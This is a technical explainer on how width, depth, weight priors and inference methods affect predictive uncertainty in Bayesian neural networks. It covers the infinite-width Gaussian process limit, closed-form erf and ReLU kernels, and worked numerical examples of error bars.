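# Width, depth and predictive uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, and the Gaussian process limit

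## What a Bayesian neural network's error bar consists of

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a fixed value for each one. Ordinary training looks for a single good setting of the weights and uses it to make predictions. The Bayesian approach gives every setting a probability based on the data, then averages the predictions from all settings, weighted by those probabilities. The spread of the individual predictions around that average gives an error bar. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the early 1990s, and researchers have since used it in astrophysics, fluid dynamics and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

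The size of the error bar depends on the data and on the designer's choices: the number of units and layers in the network, the prior distribution over the weights, and the algorithm that does the averaging.

### The network

A feedforward network turns an input into an output layer by layer. With one hidden layer the whole computation fits on a line:

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ h(aⱼ + Σₖ uⱼₖ xₖ),  j = 1, …, H

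The input x has components xₖ. Each of the H hidden units computes a weighted sum of them with its own weights uⱼₖ, adds a constant aⱼ (a bias), and applies an activation function h. Common choices for h are tanh, which increases smoothly from −1 to 1, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values, with weights vⱼ, plus a bias b. The symbol w denotes all the weights and biases. With a single input, each hidden unit has three parameters (two weights and a bias) and the output bias adds one more, so a network of 50 hidden units has 151.

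The network's width is H, and its depth, L, is the number of hidden layers. A deeper network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into the next.

In the research literature, a "shallow" network is one with a single hidden layer, however many units it has. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) and *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* (2026) both use the word this way. Informally, "shallow" often means having few units, but "narrow" is the better word for that. Neal (2022), in *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, plots a function drawn from a network with 10,000 hidden units, and a one-hidden-layer network of that size is shallow but not narrow. Some authors also count the output as a layer, so a "two-layer" network in their papers usually has one hidden layer.

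### From prior to prediction

Bishop (1995), in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks*, sets out the steps. They begin with a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. Next comes the likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the observed data D if w were the right setting. For regression the standard assumption is that each observation y equals f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance s², so the likelihood drops as the squared misses grow. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

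p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities add up to one. The negative logarithm of the right-hand side is, up to constants, a sum of squared errors plus a penalty on large weights, which is the ordinary training objective with weight decay. Conventional training therefore finds the peak of the posterior and ignores the rest of the distribution.

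To predict the output y at a new input x, the Bayesian method averages over the whole posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

This is the posterior predictive distribution. Its integral has no closed form for a neural network, so in practice one samples weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and averages their predictions.

### Noise variance and function variance

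The error bar at x is the standard deviation of the posterior predictive distribution, or a multiple of it. The law of total variance splits its square into two terms:

Var[y | x, D] = s² + Var[f(x; w)]

where the variance on the right runs over weight settings drawn from the posterior. The derivation is short. For a fixed w, y has mean f(x; w) and variance s². The total variance is the average of the inner variances, which is s², plus the variance of the inner means.

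The variance of the noise in the observations, s², is called the aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the function is called the epistemic uncertainty. More data would reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. When the noise is the same at every input, as it is here, any change in the error bar from one input to another comes from the variance of the function, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) points out in setting up its experiments.

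Suppose the posterior consisted of just four equally probable weight settings, and the noise variance were 0.04.

| Input | Four predictions | Function variance | Total variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to training data | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.21 |
| In a gap between data | 1.0, 1.2, 1.6, 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

The error bar is almost all noise near the data and mostly disagreement between the four settings in the gap. If an algorithm understates the function variance in the gap tenfold, at 0.01, the total variance falls to 0.05 and the standard deviation to 0.22, so the error bar is about as narrow in the gap as near the data. With noise variance 1 instead of 0.04, the same tenfold mistake would shrink the error bar by only about 4 per cent, and a test on noisy observations could easily miss it. It is therefore better to compare architectures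 on function variance alone.

The noise can vary with the input. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) generated 750 points from a sine curve whose noise rose and fell with x, with few points in two stretches of the input. They fitted a BNN with two hidden layers of 20 units and separated epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, using entropy rather than variance. The epistemic part was high where data were scarce, but the total did not identify those regions because the changing noise dominated the total.

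*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the usual split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contains contradictions. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, shows that definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite answers. Suppose a learner has narrowed the possibilities down to two models, each certain and each contradicting the other. Epistemic uncertainty is as high as it can be if it means disagreement among the surviving models, but close to zero if it means how many models survive. The function variance measures disagreement. It is well defined whatever one calls it, and nothing below depends on the labels.

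Function variance combines uncertainty about which features are right with uncertainty about the output weights given those features. Once the hidden weights are fixed, a one-hidden-layer network is a linear regression on H features, and Bayes' rule has an exact solution for the output weights. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) used this to compute exact predictive distributions under an artificial prior. They drew 200,000 random settings of the hidden weights, solved the regression for each, and weighted the answers by how well each set of features accounted for the data. With 10 inputs, up to 98 per cent of the settings contributed appreciably at some network and data sizes. With more inputs, and about as many hidden units as data points, often only one did. An approximation that relies on one good setting of the hidden weights may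 therefore lose little or a great deal, depending on the number of inputs, hidden units and data points.

### What counts as overconfident

A model is overconfident when its error bars are too narrow, or its class probabilities too extreme, for the errors it makes. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The usual tests of error bars measure coverage, the share of true values that fall inside the predicted intervals.

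In the example above, if observations in the gap scatter around the mean prediction as a Gaussian with variance 0.14, the faulty algorithm's nominal 95 per cent interval, calculated from a variance of 0.05, would cover about 76 per cent of them.

Researchers also use "overconfident" in a slightly different sense. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), Foong, Burt and colleagues call an approximate error bar overconfident if it is smaller than the one exact Bayesian inference would give. An algorithm that is overconfident in this sense can still have decent coverage, since the exact error bar may itself be too wide, and one that isn't can have terrible coverage if the model is bad. The meaning of a claim about width or depth depends a good deal on which sense the author is using.

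### Gaussian processes

Much of this work uses a Gaussian process (GP) as its standard of comparison. A GP is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, often set to zero, and a kernel k(x, x′) completely specify a GP. The kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

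A common kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/2). With this kernel, function values at inputs 0.1 apart have correlation 0.995, which falls to 0.61 at distance 1 and about 0.01 at distance 3. Functions drawn from this GP are therefore smooth, and their values at inputs a few units apart are nearly independent. One can draw such a function by choosing, say, 100 inputs on a grid, filling a 100 × 100 matrix with kernel values, sampling a single vector from the Gaussian with that covariance, and connecting the points.

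Random straight lines are an even simpler case, and the chapter *Regression* in Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006) treats the general form. Let f(x) = w₁ + w₂x, with both weights drawn independently from a Gaussian of mean 0 and variance 1. Any set of values of f is then jointly Gaussian, with kernel 1 + xx′. The variance of f(x) is 1 at x = 0 and 10 at x = 3. The distribution over the two weights thus defines a distribution over functions, which the kernel describes without reference to the weights.

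Rasmussen (2023) points out in *Gaussian Processes* that the prior on a neural network's weights induces a prior over functions in the same way. For a network of finite width this prior is not Gaussian, because the output contains products of a random weight and a nonlinear function of other random weights. Neal showed that it approaches a GP as the hidden layer widens, provided the prior on the weights is scaled down suitably. This limit is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP).

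### Prior, exact posterior, approximate posterior

Arguments about whether bigger networks are more or less certain often run three questions together.

The architecture affects the prior over functions, which describes the model before it has seen data. A network with one tanh unit can only produce a single smooth step, up or down, while one with 100 units can rise and fall repeatedly. Depth and the scale of the weight prior also matter. Foong and colleagues note that giving every weight a variance of 1, a common default, produces a standard deviation of roughly 1,000 at the origin for a network of four hidden layers with 50 units each, which is far too large for data of ordinary scale. However, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* that the predictive performance of large networks barely changed with the scale or shape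 of the weight prior, and concluded that architecture matters more. Their evidence comes mostly from classification scores, so it is a weak guide to the function variance of a regression network.

Results about the prior do not automatically carry over to the posterior. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved separately, in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*, that the exact posterior of a wide BNN also converges to the posterior of the limiting GP. For networks of finite width, the standard reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that draws from the exact posterior if run long enough. Izmailov and colleagues spread the computation over 512 specialised processors, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

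Software for Bayesian neural networks almost always uses an approximation to the posterior that takes less computation. Mean-field variational inference (MFVI), for example, replaces the posterior with independent Gaussians, one for each weight. Foong and colleagues tested a one-hidden-layer network of 50 ReLU units on two separate clusters of points. HMC and the limiting GP gave nearly the same error bars, much wider between the clusters than at them, but MFVI's error bars were as narrow between the clusters as at them. HMC and MFVI used the same model, prior and width, so the approximation caused the missing uncertainty. Izmailov and colleagues point out that a method can score well on benchmarks without coming close to the exact Bayesian average.

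### The claim about small networks

Many people believe that small, shallow networks are overconfident, and that adding units and layers raises their uncertainty towards that of the Gaussian process.

The posterior covers only functions that the model can produce, and if none of them is close to the truth, enough data will still make it settle on one. Slides from the University of Edinburgh show this with a straight line fitted to data that no straight line fits, captioned "Posterior very certain despite blatant misfit." Neal's objection to networks with a handful of hidden units is similar, since the real function is seldom a sum of three tanh curves.

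But the belief takes several things for granted. The mismatch argument needs enough data to pin down a wrong function, and with few data points a narrow network can still be quite unsure. The argument doesn't show that adding a second hidden layer has the same effect as adding units to the first, or that uncertainty increases steadily as the network approaches the limit. It also concerns the exact posterior, while most people who test it will use an approximate one. A wide error bar can also be wrong. Fisher and Marzouk found, under a prior concentrated on the hidden weights that best suit the training data, that predictive variance grew as the network, input dimension and data set grew in proportion. They doubt that the full Bayesian prediction is well calibrated in such cases.

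## Scaling the weight prior so that width has a limit

Comparing networks of different widths requires a rule for how the weight prior changes with the number of hidden units, H. Neal (1994) found that the prior over functions approaches a limit as H grows if the variance of the output weights is proportional to 1/H. If each weight instead has the same variance at every width, the functions keep getting larger as the network grows. Neal republished the argument as a book chapter, *Priors for Infinite Networks* (1996).

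### From a sum of hidden units to a Gaussian process

Write hⱼ(x) for the value of hidden unit j at input x. The network with one hidden layer is then

f(x) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ hⱼ(x),  j = 1, …, H

Under the prior, all weights and biases are independent with mean zero. The output bias b is Gaussian with variance σ₀², and each output weight vⱼ has variance σᵥ²/H. The incoming weights and bias have the same distribution for every hidden unit.

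Take a single input x. The term vⱼhⱼ(x) is a product of two independent quantities, one of which has mean zero, so the term has mean zero and variance (σᵥ²/H) E[h(x)²]. Different terms are independent because no two hidden units share a weight. Adding up H of them, plus the bias, gives

Var f(x) = σ₀² + σᵥ² E[h(x)²]

H cancels, so the variance stays fixed as H grows. The terms of the sum are independent and identically distributed with finite variance, so by the central limit theorem f(x) approaches a Gaussian with the variance above as H grows.

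At two inputs x and x′, the same output weight vⱼ multiplies both hⱼ(x) and hⱼ(x′), which makes f(x) and f(x′) correlated. Products involving two different units average to zero, and what remains is

k(x, x′) = σ₀² + σᵥ² E[h(x) h(x′)]

For a GP, the values at any set of inputs must also be jointly Gaussian. For any inputs x₁, …, xₘ and constants t₁, …, tₘ, the combination Σᵢ tᵢ f(xᵢ) equals b Σᵢ tᵢ + Σⱼ vⱼ (Σᵢ tᵢ hⱼ(xᵢ)). This is again a Gaussian plus a sum of H independent, identically distributed terms, so it too approaches a Gaussian. Random values are jointly Gaussian exactly when every such combination is Gaussian, so the limit is a GP with kernel k. Williams, in *Computing with infinite networks*, called Neal's argument an existence proof and calculated the expectation in the kernel for particular activation functions.

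### What happens without the scaling

If the variance of each output weight stays the same as the network widens, every new unit adds the same amount to the variance of the output, so that variance grows in proportion to H.

This growth carries over to the error bars. Suppose the function has prior variance k at two inputs, and its values there have correlation r. If the values are jointly Gaussian, a single observation at one input, with noise variance s², reduces the function variance at the other from k to

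k (1 − r² k / (k + s²))

The table gives the results when each hidden unit adds 0.01 to the prior variance, the noise variance is 0.04 and r is 0.6. The networks are wide enough for the Gaussian formula to be a good approximation.

| Width H | Prior variance | Function variance at the observed input | Function variance at the other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.038 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.040 | 6.4 |
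| 10,000 | 100 | 0.040 | 64 |

As the network widens, the error bar hardly changes at the observation but becomes much larger away from it. Increasing the weight variance a hundredfold in the 100-unit network would have nearly the same effect, so the growth is not due to width itself and doesn't show that wider networks are better at recognising where data are missing. With the 1/H scaling, all three networks would have the values in the first row. The standard deviation of about 1,000 that Foong and colleagues reported for a network with four hidden layers comes from the same effect, repeated at each layer.

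The scaling is easy to leave out by accident. The negative logarithm of the scaled Gaussian prior contains the term H vⱼ²/(2σᵥ²), so the equivalent weight-decay penalty on the output weights has to rise in proportion to H. Widening a network without changing the penalty therefore means using the unscaled prior. Many theoretical papers instead give the weights a variance that does not depend on width and put a factor of 1/√H in the formula for the network. This defines the same prior over functions as scaling the variance, and so gives the same exact posterior over functions.

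### What width still changes

With this scaling, the prior mean and covariances of a network with one hidden layer are exactly the same at every width, even H = 1, and only the shape of the distribution changes with width.

One measure of shape is the excess kurtosis, E[f⁴]/E[f²]² − 3 for a quantity with mean zero. It is zero for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with heavier tails. For a network with Gaussian output weights and no output bias it takes a few lines to work out. Given the hidden values, f(x) is a weighted sum of Gaussians and hence Gaussian itself, with variance

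S = (σᵥ²/H) Σⱼ hⱼ²

The fourth moment of a Gaussian is three times its squared variance, so E[f⁴] = 3E[S²], while E[f²] = E[S]. The excess kurtosis is therefore 3 Var(S)/E[S]². Since S is an average of H independent terms, its mean is σᵥ² E[h²] and its variance is σᵥ⁴ Var(h²)/H. Substituting these gives

excess kurtosis = 3 Var(h²) / (H E[h²]²)

A ReLU unit whose weighted input is Gaussian with variance τ² has output h = 0 with probability 1/2, so E[h²] = τ²/2, E[h⁴] = 3τ⁴/2 and Var(h²) = 5τ⁴/4. The excess kurtosis of the network's output is therefore 15/H with H hidden units, which is 1.5 for 10 units, 0.15 for 100 and 0.015 for 1,000. At 100 units, the output lies more than three standard deviations from zero in about 0.36 per cent of prior draws, compared with 0.27 per cent for a Gaussian. A network with three ReLU units and no output bias is much further from Gaussian, because all its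 units are off at a given input in one draw out of eight, which makes the output there exactly zero.

The kurtosis depends on the activation function. With small input weights tanh is nearly linear, and the same formula gives about 6/H. With very large input weights tanh units are almost always close to −1 or 1, so h² hardly varies and the excess kurtosis is close to zero at any width. A narrow network with large input weights can still be far from a GP. A single unit that jumps from −1 to 1, multiplied by a Gaussian output weight, has an exactly Gaussian output at each input, but each function drawn from it takes only two values, one the negative of the other. The values at any two inputs are therefore always equal or opposite, which is impossible for a GP with a correlation strictly between −1 and 1. Excess kurtosis at one input can show that a network is far from its limit, but a value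 near zero isn't enough to conclude that it is close.

Because a narrow network with one hidden layer has the same prior covariances as the limiting GP, its posterior is on average at least as certain. The best linear prediction of f(x) from noisy observations depends only on means and covariances, so it is the same for both, and its mean squared error equals the GP's posterior function variance. The network's exact Bayesian prediction minimizes mean squared error over all predictions, linear or not, so its error can be no larger. That error is the network's posterior function variance, averaged over data sets drawn from its own prior.

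This gives some support to the belief that small networks have narrower error bars. It doesn't show that they are overconfident, because the narrower error bars are correct for data that come from the narrow network's prior. The result also holds only on average, so a small network can have wider error bars on a particular data set, especially one that narrow networks are unlikely to generate.

### How far the conditions can be relaxed

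Neal's argument is simplest for a bounded activation function such as tanh, because h² must then have a finite mean. *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes* gives a more general theorem that covers any activation function with finite E[h²], including ReLU. The weights need not be Gaussian, but they must be independent with mean zero and finite variance, and the output weights must have variance σᵥ²/H.

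As stated, the theorem is slightly too strong. The output bias must be Gaussian, because it is a single term that nothing averages out. The distribution of the rescaled weight √H vⱼ must also stay the same as H grows, which the proof assumes when it rescales the weights. *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (Lee, Ayed and colleagues, 2022) has an example that shows why this second condition matters. Each unit is switched on with probability 2/H, and its output weight is a standard Gaussian if it is on and zero if it is off. The output weights are independent with mean zero and variance 2/H, as the theorem requires. But on average only two units are on at any width, and in the limit there is a 13.5 per cent chance that none is. For ReLU units, the excess kurtosis of their weighted sum tends to 9 instead of the Gaussian value of zero.

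Weights of unequal size can also prevent a Gaussian limit. In *Beyond Gaussian Processes*, Der and Lee give an example in which the output weight of hidden unit j is 2⁻ʲ or −2⁻ʲ with equal probability (j = 1, 2, …). If the hidden units take the values −1 and 1, the output at any input is uniform between −1 and 1 in the limit, and the first unit accounts for three-quarters of its variance. Der and Lee show that independent weights of unequal variance still lead to a GP if they satisfy the Lindeberg condition, which requires, roughly, that no single term dominates the sum. Bounded weights satisfy it whenever their total variance grows without limit.

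Some priors with a Gaussian limit approach it faster than others. The excess kurtosis of a ReLU network's output is (6κ − 3)/H, where κ = E[v⁴]/E[v²]². A Gaussian prior has κ = 3, which gives 15/H. A Laplace prior on the output weights, often used to encourage sparsity, has κ = 6, which gives 33/H, so it needs 2.2 times as many units to reach the same excess kurtosis.

Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, bounds the distance between the whole distribution and its limit. If the weights have enough finite moments, the biases are Gaussian and the activation function has limited slope, the distance at one input shrinks at least as fast as 1/√H. The same rate holds at several inputs under further conditions. With Gaussian weights, ReLU units and suitable variances, the bound at one input improves to order L/H, which for a single hidden layer is the same 1/H rate as in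 the kurtosis.

*Gaussian equivalence for CNN with non-Gaussian weights* (Bassetti and De Palma, 2026) extends the limit to convolutional networks, which apply the same small sets of weights at every position of an image. Each set produces one channel, and width here means the number of channels in a layer. For ReLU networks, convergence at any finite set of inputs needs weights with slightly more than two finite moments. The proof that the whole random function converges requires many more, over 3,072 for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, because the requirement rises with the number of input values. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) also extends convergence from finitely many inputs to whole functions, for networks with one hidden layer. Whole-function convergence matters for questions such as the function's maximum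 over an interval. An error bar at one new input involves only that input and the n training inputs, so convergence at finitely many inputs is enough.

### Weights with infinite variance

The ordinary central limit theorem doesn't apply to distributions whose tails are so heavy that their variance is infinite, such as the Cauchy. Neal was interested in using such distributions as priors because he disliked how the output weights behave in the Gaussian limit. Each one shrinks to zero, so no hidden unit matters individually and none can represent a feature of the data.

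The relevant distributions are the symmetric stable ones, which have an index α between 0 and 2. The Gaussian has α = 2 and the Cauchy has α = 1. If H independent variables have such a distribution, their sum divided by H^(1/α) has the same distribution. For the network to have a limit, the scale of the output weights must therefore shrink as H^(−1/α), which is 1/√H for the Gaussian and 1/H for the Cauchy. Neal showed that the output at each input then has a stable distribution. Der and Lee completed the proof for any set of inputs, and Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, extended the result to several hidden layers.

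With Gaussian output weights of variance 1/H, the largest weight has a median size of about 0.27 for 100 units, 0.04 for 10,000 and 0.005 for a million. With Cauchy weights of scale 1/H, the median stays at about 0.92 at all three widths. Under the Cauchy prior, a few units therefore have large effects at any width, and if the units are step-shaped, they produce visible jumps in the function.

A GP is a poor reference for a network with such a prior, because the network approaches a different process as it widens. The output has infinite variance under the prior, so an interval between two quantiles is a safer error bar than the standard deviation. Der and Lee discuss one simple family of stable processes, a GP multiplied by a heavy-tailed random factor, which has the same predictive mean as the GP but a very different distribution around it. Comparing predictive means alone would miss this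 difference.

Inference can now be done directly with the non-Gaussian limits. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* develops a method for one hidden layer, and *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024) develops one for deep networks. As late as 2022, Neal said there was no feasible way to do this, and thought that was a reason to keep using actual networks.

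### Dependent weights

Besides heavy tails, another way to keep individual units important is to give each hidden unit its own random variance, shared by all the weights leaving it, as Lee and colleagues do. These weights are dependent, because they all tend to be large when the unit's variance is large. Several priors used for shrinking or pruning networks have this form.

The limit depends on the sum of these variances over the layer. If the sum converges to a constant as the layer widens, as it does for ordinary Gaussian weights, the network still tends to a GP. If the sum remains random, the limit is a mixture of GPs. To sample from this mixture, one draws a kernel at random, then a function from the GP with that kernel. Lee and colleagues work through examples for a ReLU network with one hidden layer.

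| Distribution of each unit's variance | Limit | Does the largest weight shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 2/H | GP | Yes |
| Inverse gamma, scale proportional to 1/H | GP | Yes |
| 1 with probability 2/H, otherwise 0 | Mixture of GPs | No |
| Beta(1/H, 1/2) | Mixture of GPs | No |
| Square of a half-Cauchy variable, scaled by 1/H² (horseshoe) | Mixture of GPs, with Cauchy outputs | No |

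The first four all have an expected total variance of 2 in the limit, so two priors with matching variances may still differ at large width.

With a fixed kernel and fixed noise variance, a single GP's function variance depends on where the training inputs are but not on the observed outputs. In a mixture of GPs, the outputs make some kernels more probable than others, so surprising observations can widen the error bars. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, identified the limiting posterior for these networks when the noise is Gaussian. It is again a mixture of Gaussians if the random covariance matrix is invertible, which they show is true under mild conditions. They take the layers to infinite width one at a time, and also give conditions under which the order makes no difference.

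Many users don't know what σᵥ should be and put a prior on it, which also produces a mixture. For each value of σᵥ the wide network is a GP, so averaging over σᵥ gives a mixture of GPs with different amplitudes. Apollonio and colleagues mention earlier work in which an inverse-gamma prior on the variance of both the last layer and the noise leads to a Student-t process, which resembles a GP but has heavier tails.

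### Why the size of the network need not be limited

In the early 1990s, practitioners usually avoided overfitting by limiting the number of units and layers, along with using weight decay and early stopping. Neal concluded from the infinite-width limit that, with suitable priors, there is "no need to limit the size of the network" to avoid overfitting.

Adding units to a network with a scaled prior doesn't keep adding flexibility. Once the network is wide, its prior over functions is already close to the limit, so doubling the width H leaves it almost unchanged. The theorem of Hron and colleagues implies that the exact posterior then changes little too. Maximum likelihood training instead selects the single best fit, and every extra unit gives it more ways to fit the noise.

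In a wide network, quantities other than width control complexity, such as the scale of the input weights. Neal draws functions from networks of 1,000 hidden units, and they are much wigglier when the input weights have standard deviation 5 than when they have standard deviation 1. He recommends treating this scale as unknown, with a prior that covers a few orders of magnitude, so that the data can determine it.

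The conclusion depends on the scaling. In the unscaled example above, the posterior mean at the observed input is 96 per cent of the observed value with 100 units and 99.96 per cent with 10,000, so the network follows the noise more closely as it widens. Neal expects a well-chosen model and prior to avoid overfitting with any amount of data, but still considers it prudent in practice to hold out some data for validation.

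## Computing the infinite-width prediction as a yardstick

The kernel of Neal's limiting GP contains an average over random hidden units, E[h(x) h(x′)]. Williams derived a formula for this average for two kinds of unit. With it, one can compute an infinitely wide network's prediction and error bar in a few lines of matrix algebra, without sampling weights. Williams remarked that infinite networks may, paradoxically, be easier to compute with than finite ones.

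### Kernels in closed form

Adding a constant 1 to the front of the input x gives x̃ = (1, x). A hidden unit's weighted input, including its bias, is then u·x̃, where the vector u holds the bias and the weights. If u is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the weighted inputs at x and x′ are jointly Gaussian with covariance x̃ᵀΣx̃′. The average E[h(x) h(x′)] is therefore an integral over only two variables, however many components the input has. It can be evaluated numerically, and for some activation functions it has an exact solution.

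Williams first took the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that looks very much like tanh after rescaling. The result is

E[h(x) h(x′)] = (2/π) arcsin( 2x̃ᵀΣx̃′ / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃′ᵀΣx̃′)) )

He derived it by multiplying the argument of one of the two error functions by a dummy parameter, differentiating with respect to that parameter to get an easier integral, and then integrating back. When all the input weights have the same variance and the inputs are far from the origin, the formula approaches 1 − 2θ/π, where θ is the angle between the two inputs. Distant inputs in the same direction are therefore almost perfectly correlated, while those in opposite directions are almost perfectly anticorrelated because most S-shaped units are near 1 at one input and near −1 at the other.

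His second case was a layer of Gaussian bumps, units that are active only near a centre, with the centres drawn from a Gaussian around the origin. If the centres are spread very widely, the kernel becomes proportional to exp(−|x − x′|²/(4σ²)), where σ is the width of a bump. For σ² = 1/2 this is the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) from the first section, so one of the most common GPs is approximately an infinitely wide network of bumps. An exact match would require output weights with infinite variance, and the central limit theorem would then no longer apply.

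The formula for ReLU came later, from Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. They wanted kernels that imitate large neural networks for use in support vector machines, a method of classification that gives no error bars. With hidden weights and biases of variance 1,

E[h(x) h(x′)] = (1/2π) |x̃| |x̃′| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where θ is now the angle between the extended inputs x̃ and x̃′. Applying the formula repeatedly gives kernels for deeper networks.

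Cho and Saul's version, the arc-cosine kernel, is twice the expression above. This factor of two is easy to miss when moving between papers, and it doubles the prior variance of every function value. A tutorial by RBC Borealis, a research institute, uses the 1/(2π) form and adds the variance of an output bias.

### From the kernel to the prediction

Suppose there are n training inputs with observed outputs y, and a new input x*. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k* the vector of n kernel values between x* and each of them. Under the prior, the n noisy observations and f(x*) are jointly Gaussian, so Bayes' rule amounts to conditioning one part of a Gaussian vector on another:

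posterior mean of f(x*) = k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

function variance at x* = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k*

The mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. In the variance, the first term is the prior variance at x*, and the second is the reduction due to the observations. This reduction is large if the function's value at x* is strongly correlated with its values at the training inputs. The inverse matrix discounts observations for noise, through s², and for redundancy, so two observations at almost the same input count for less than two far apart. For a single observation, the formula reduces to the one used for the table in the previous section. The error bar for a new noisy observation is based on the function variance plus s².

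The calculation does not involve width, but it grows quickly with the number of data points, n. According to the chapter *Regression*, factorising the covariance matrix K takes n³/6 operations, and the variance at each new input takes another n²/2. Factorisation therefore takes about 170 million operations for 1,000 points and 170 billion for 10,000. At 100,000 points, storing K in double precision takes 80 gigabytes. When Rasmussen and Williams modelled a robot arm from 44,484 examples, they used an approximation with a subset of 4,096. *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks* (Juengermann, Laasri and Merkle, 2022) puts the limit of common exact methods at a few thousand points, but cites a parallel computation on graphics processors that reached a million.

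### Two observations worked through

The example network has one input, infinitely many ReLU units, hidden weights and biases of variance 1, σᵥ² = 1 and no output bias. The training data are one observation at x = −1 and one at x = 1, with noise variance 0.01.

The extended inputs (1, −1) and (1, 1) both have length √2 and are perpendicular, so the kernel is 1 between each input and itself and 1/π ≈ 0.318 between the two. The matrix K + s²I has rows (1.01, 0.318) and (0.318, 1.01), and its inverse has rows (1.099, −0.346) and (−0.346, 1.099).

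At x = 0 the extended input is (1, 0), which has length 1 and makes an angle of 45 degrees with both training inputs. The prior variance is 0.5 and both entries of k* are 0.534. Conditioning on the training data reduces the variance by 2 × 0.534² × (1.099 − 0.346) ≈ 0.430, leaving a function variance of 0.070. At x = 3 the prior variance is 5, k* is (0.284, 2.023) and the reduction is 4.19, leaving 0.81. At x = 1 the prior variance is 1 and the reduction is 0.990, leaving 0.0099.

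The last column of the table shows the same calculation for erf units, with the same settings. Negative inputs give the same values as positive ones.

| Input x | Prior variance, ReLU | Function variance, ReLU | Standard deviation, ReLU | Function variance, erf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.27 | 0.067 |
| 1 (observed) | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.0098 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.076 |
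| 3 | 5 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 13 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.23 |

At the observed input, the function variance is just under the noise variance, because a single noisy observation can hardly reduce it further. Halfway between the observations the standard deviation is 2.7 times as large, and at x = 3 it is nine times as large. When people describe a network's error bars as GP-like, they usually mean this pattern of narrow bars at the data, wider ones in the gaps and still wider ones beyond the data. If an approximate method applied to the same model gave a variance of 0.01 at x = 0, it would understate the variance there by six-sevenths.

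The activation function affects how fast the error bars widen beyond the data. The ReLU network has prior variance (1 + x²)/2, and its functions become straight lines far from the origin, so its posterior standard deviation eventually grows by about 0.44 per unit of x. An erf network has bounded units, and its function variance levels off at about 0.37. The two networks agree to within 5 per cent halfway between the observations but differ 14-fold at x = 5. A GP is therefore a fair standard for a finite network only if both have the same activation function, weight prior and noise variance.

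The error bar doesn't always widen between observations. If the same ReLU network has its two observations at x = 9 and x = 11 instead, the function variance is about 0.007 and 0.008 at the observed inputs and 0.005 halfway between them, so the error bar is narrowest in the gap. A ReLU unit bends where its weighted input crosses zero. With these priors, half of all units bend between −1 and 1, but only 0.6 per cent bend between 9 and 11. The network's function is therefore almost certainly a straight line there, and two noisy points on a straight line determine its midpoint more precisely than either end. Someone who forgets to centre the inputs could blame the network's width or the inference method for an error bar that the exact infinite-width answer also has.

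### Why the exact posterior of a wide network agrees with it

The calculation above takes the infinite-width limit of the prior and then conditions on the data, whereas a real network's posterior comes from conditioning first. Hron and colleagues proved that both orders give the same limit for any finite data set that stays fixed as the network widens.

They assume that the prior over functions converges and that the data have positive average likelihood under the limiting prior. The likelihood must be a bounded, continuous function of only the network's outputs at the training inputs, and this function must be the same at every width. Gaussian noise of fixed variance and the usual softmax likelihood for classification both meet these conditions.

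The proof is short. Write ℓ(f) for the likelihood of the data given the function f, and let g(f) be any bounded, continuous quantity that depends on the function. By Bayes' rule,

E[g(f) | D] = E[g(f) ℓ(f)] / E[ℓ(f)]

where both averages on the right run over the prior. Each is the average of a bounded, continuous quantity, so each converges when the prior does. The denominator has a positive limit, so the ratio converges too.

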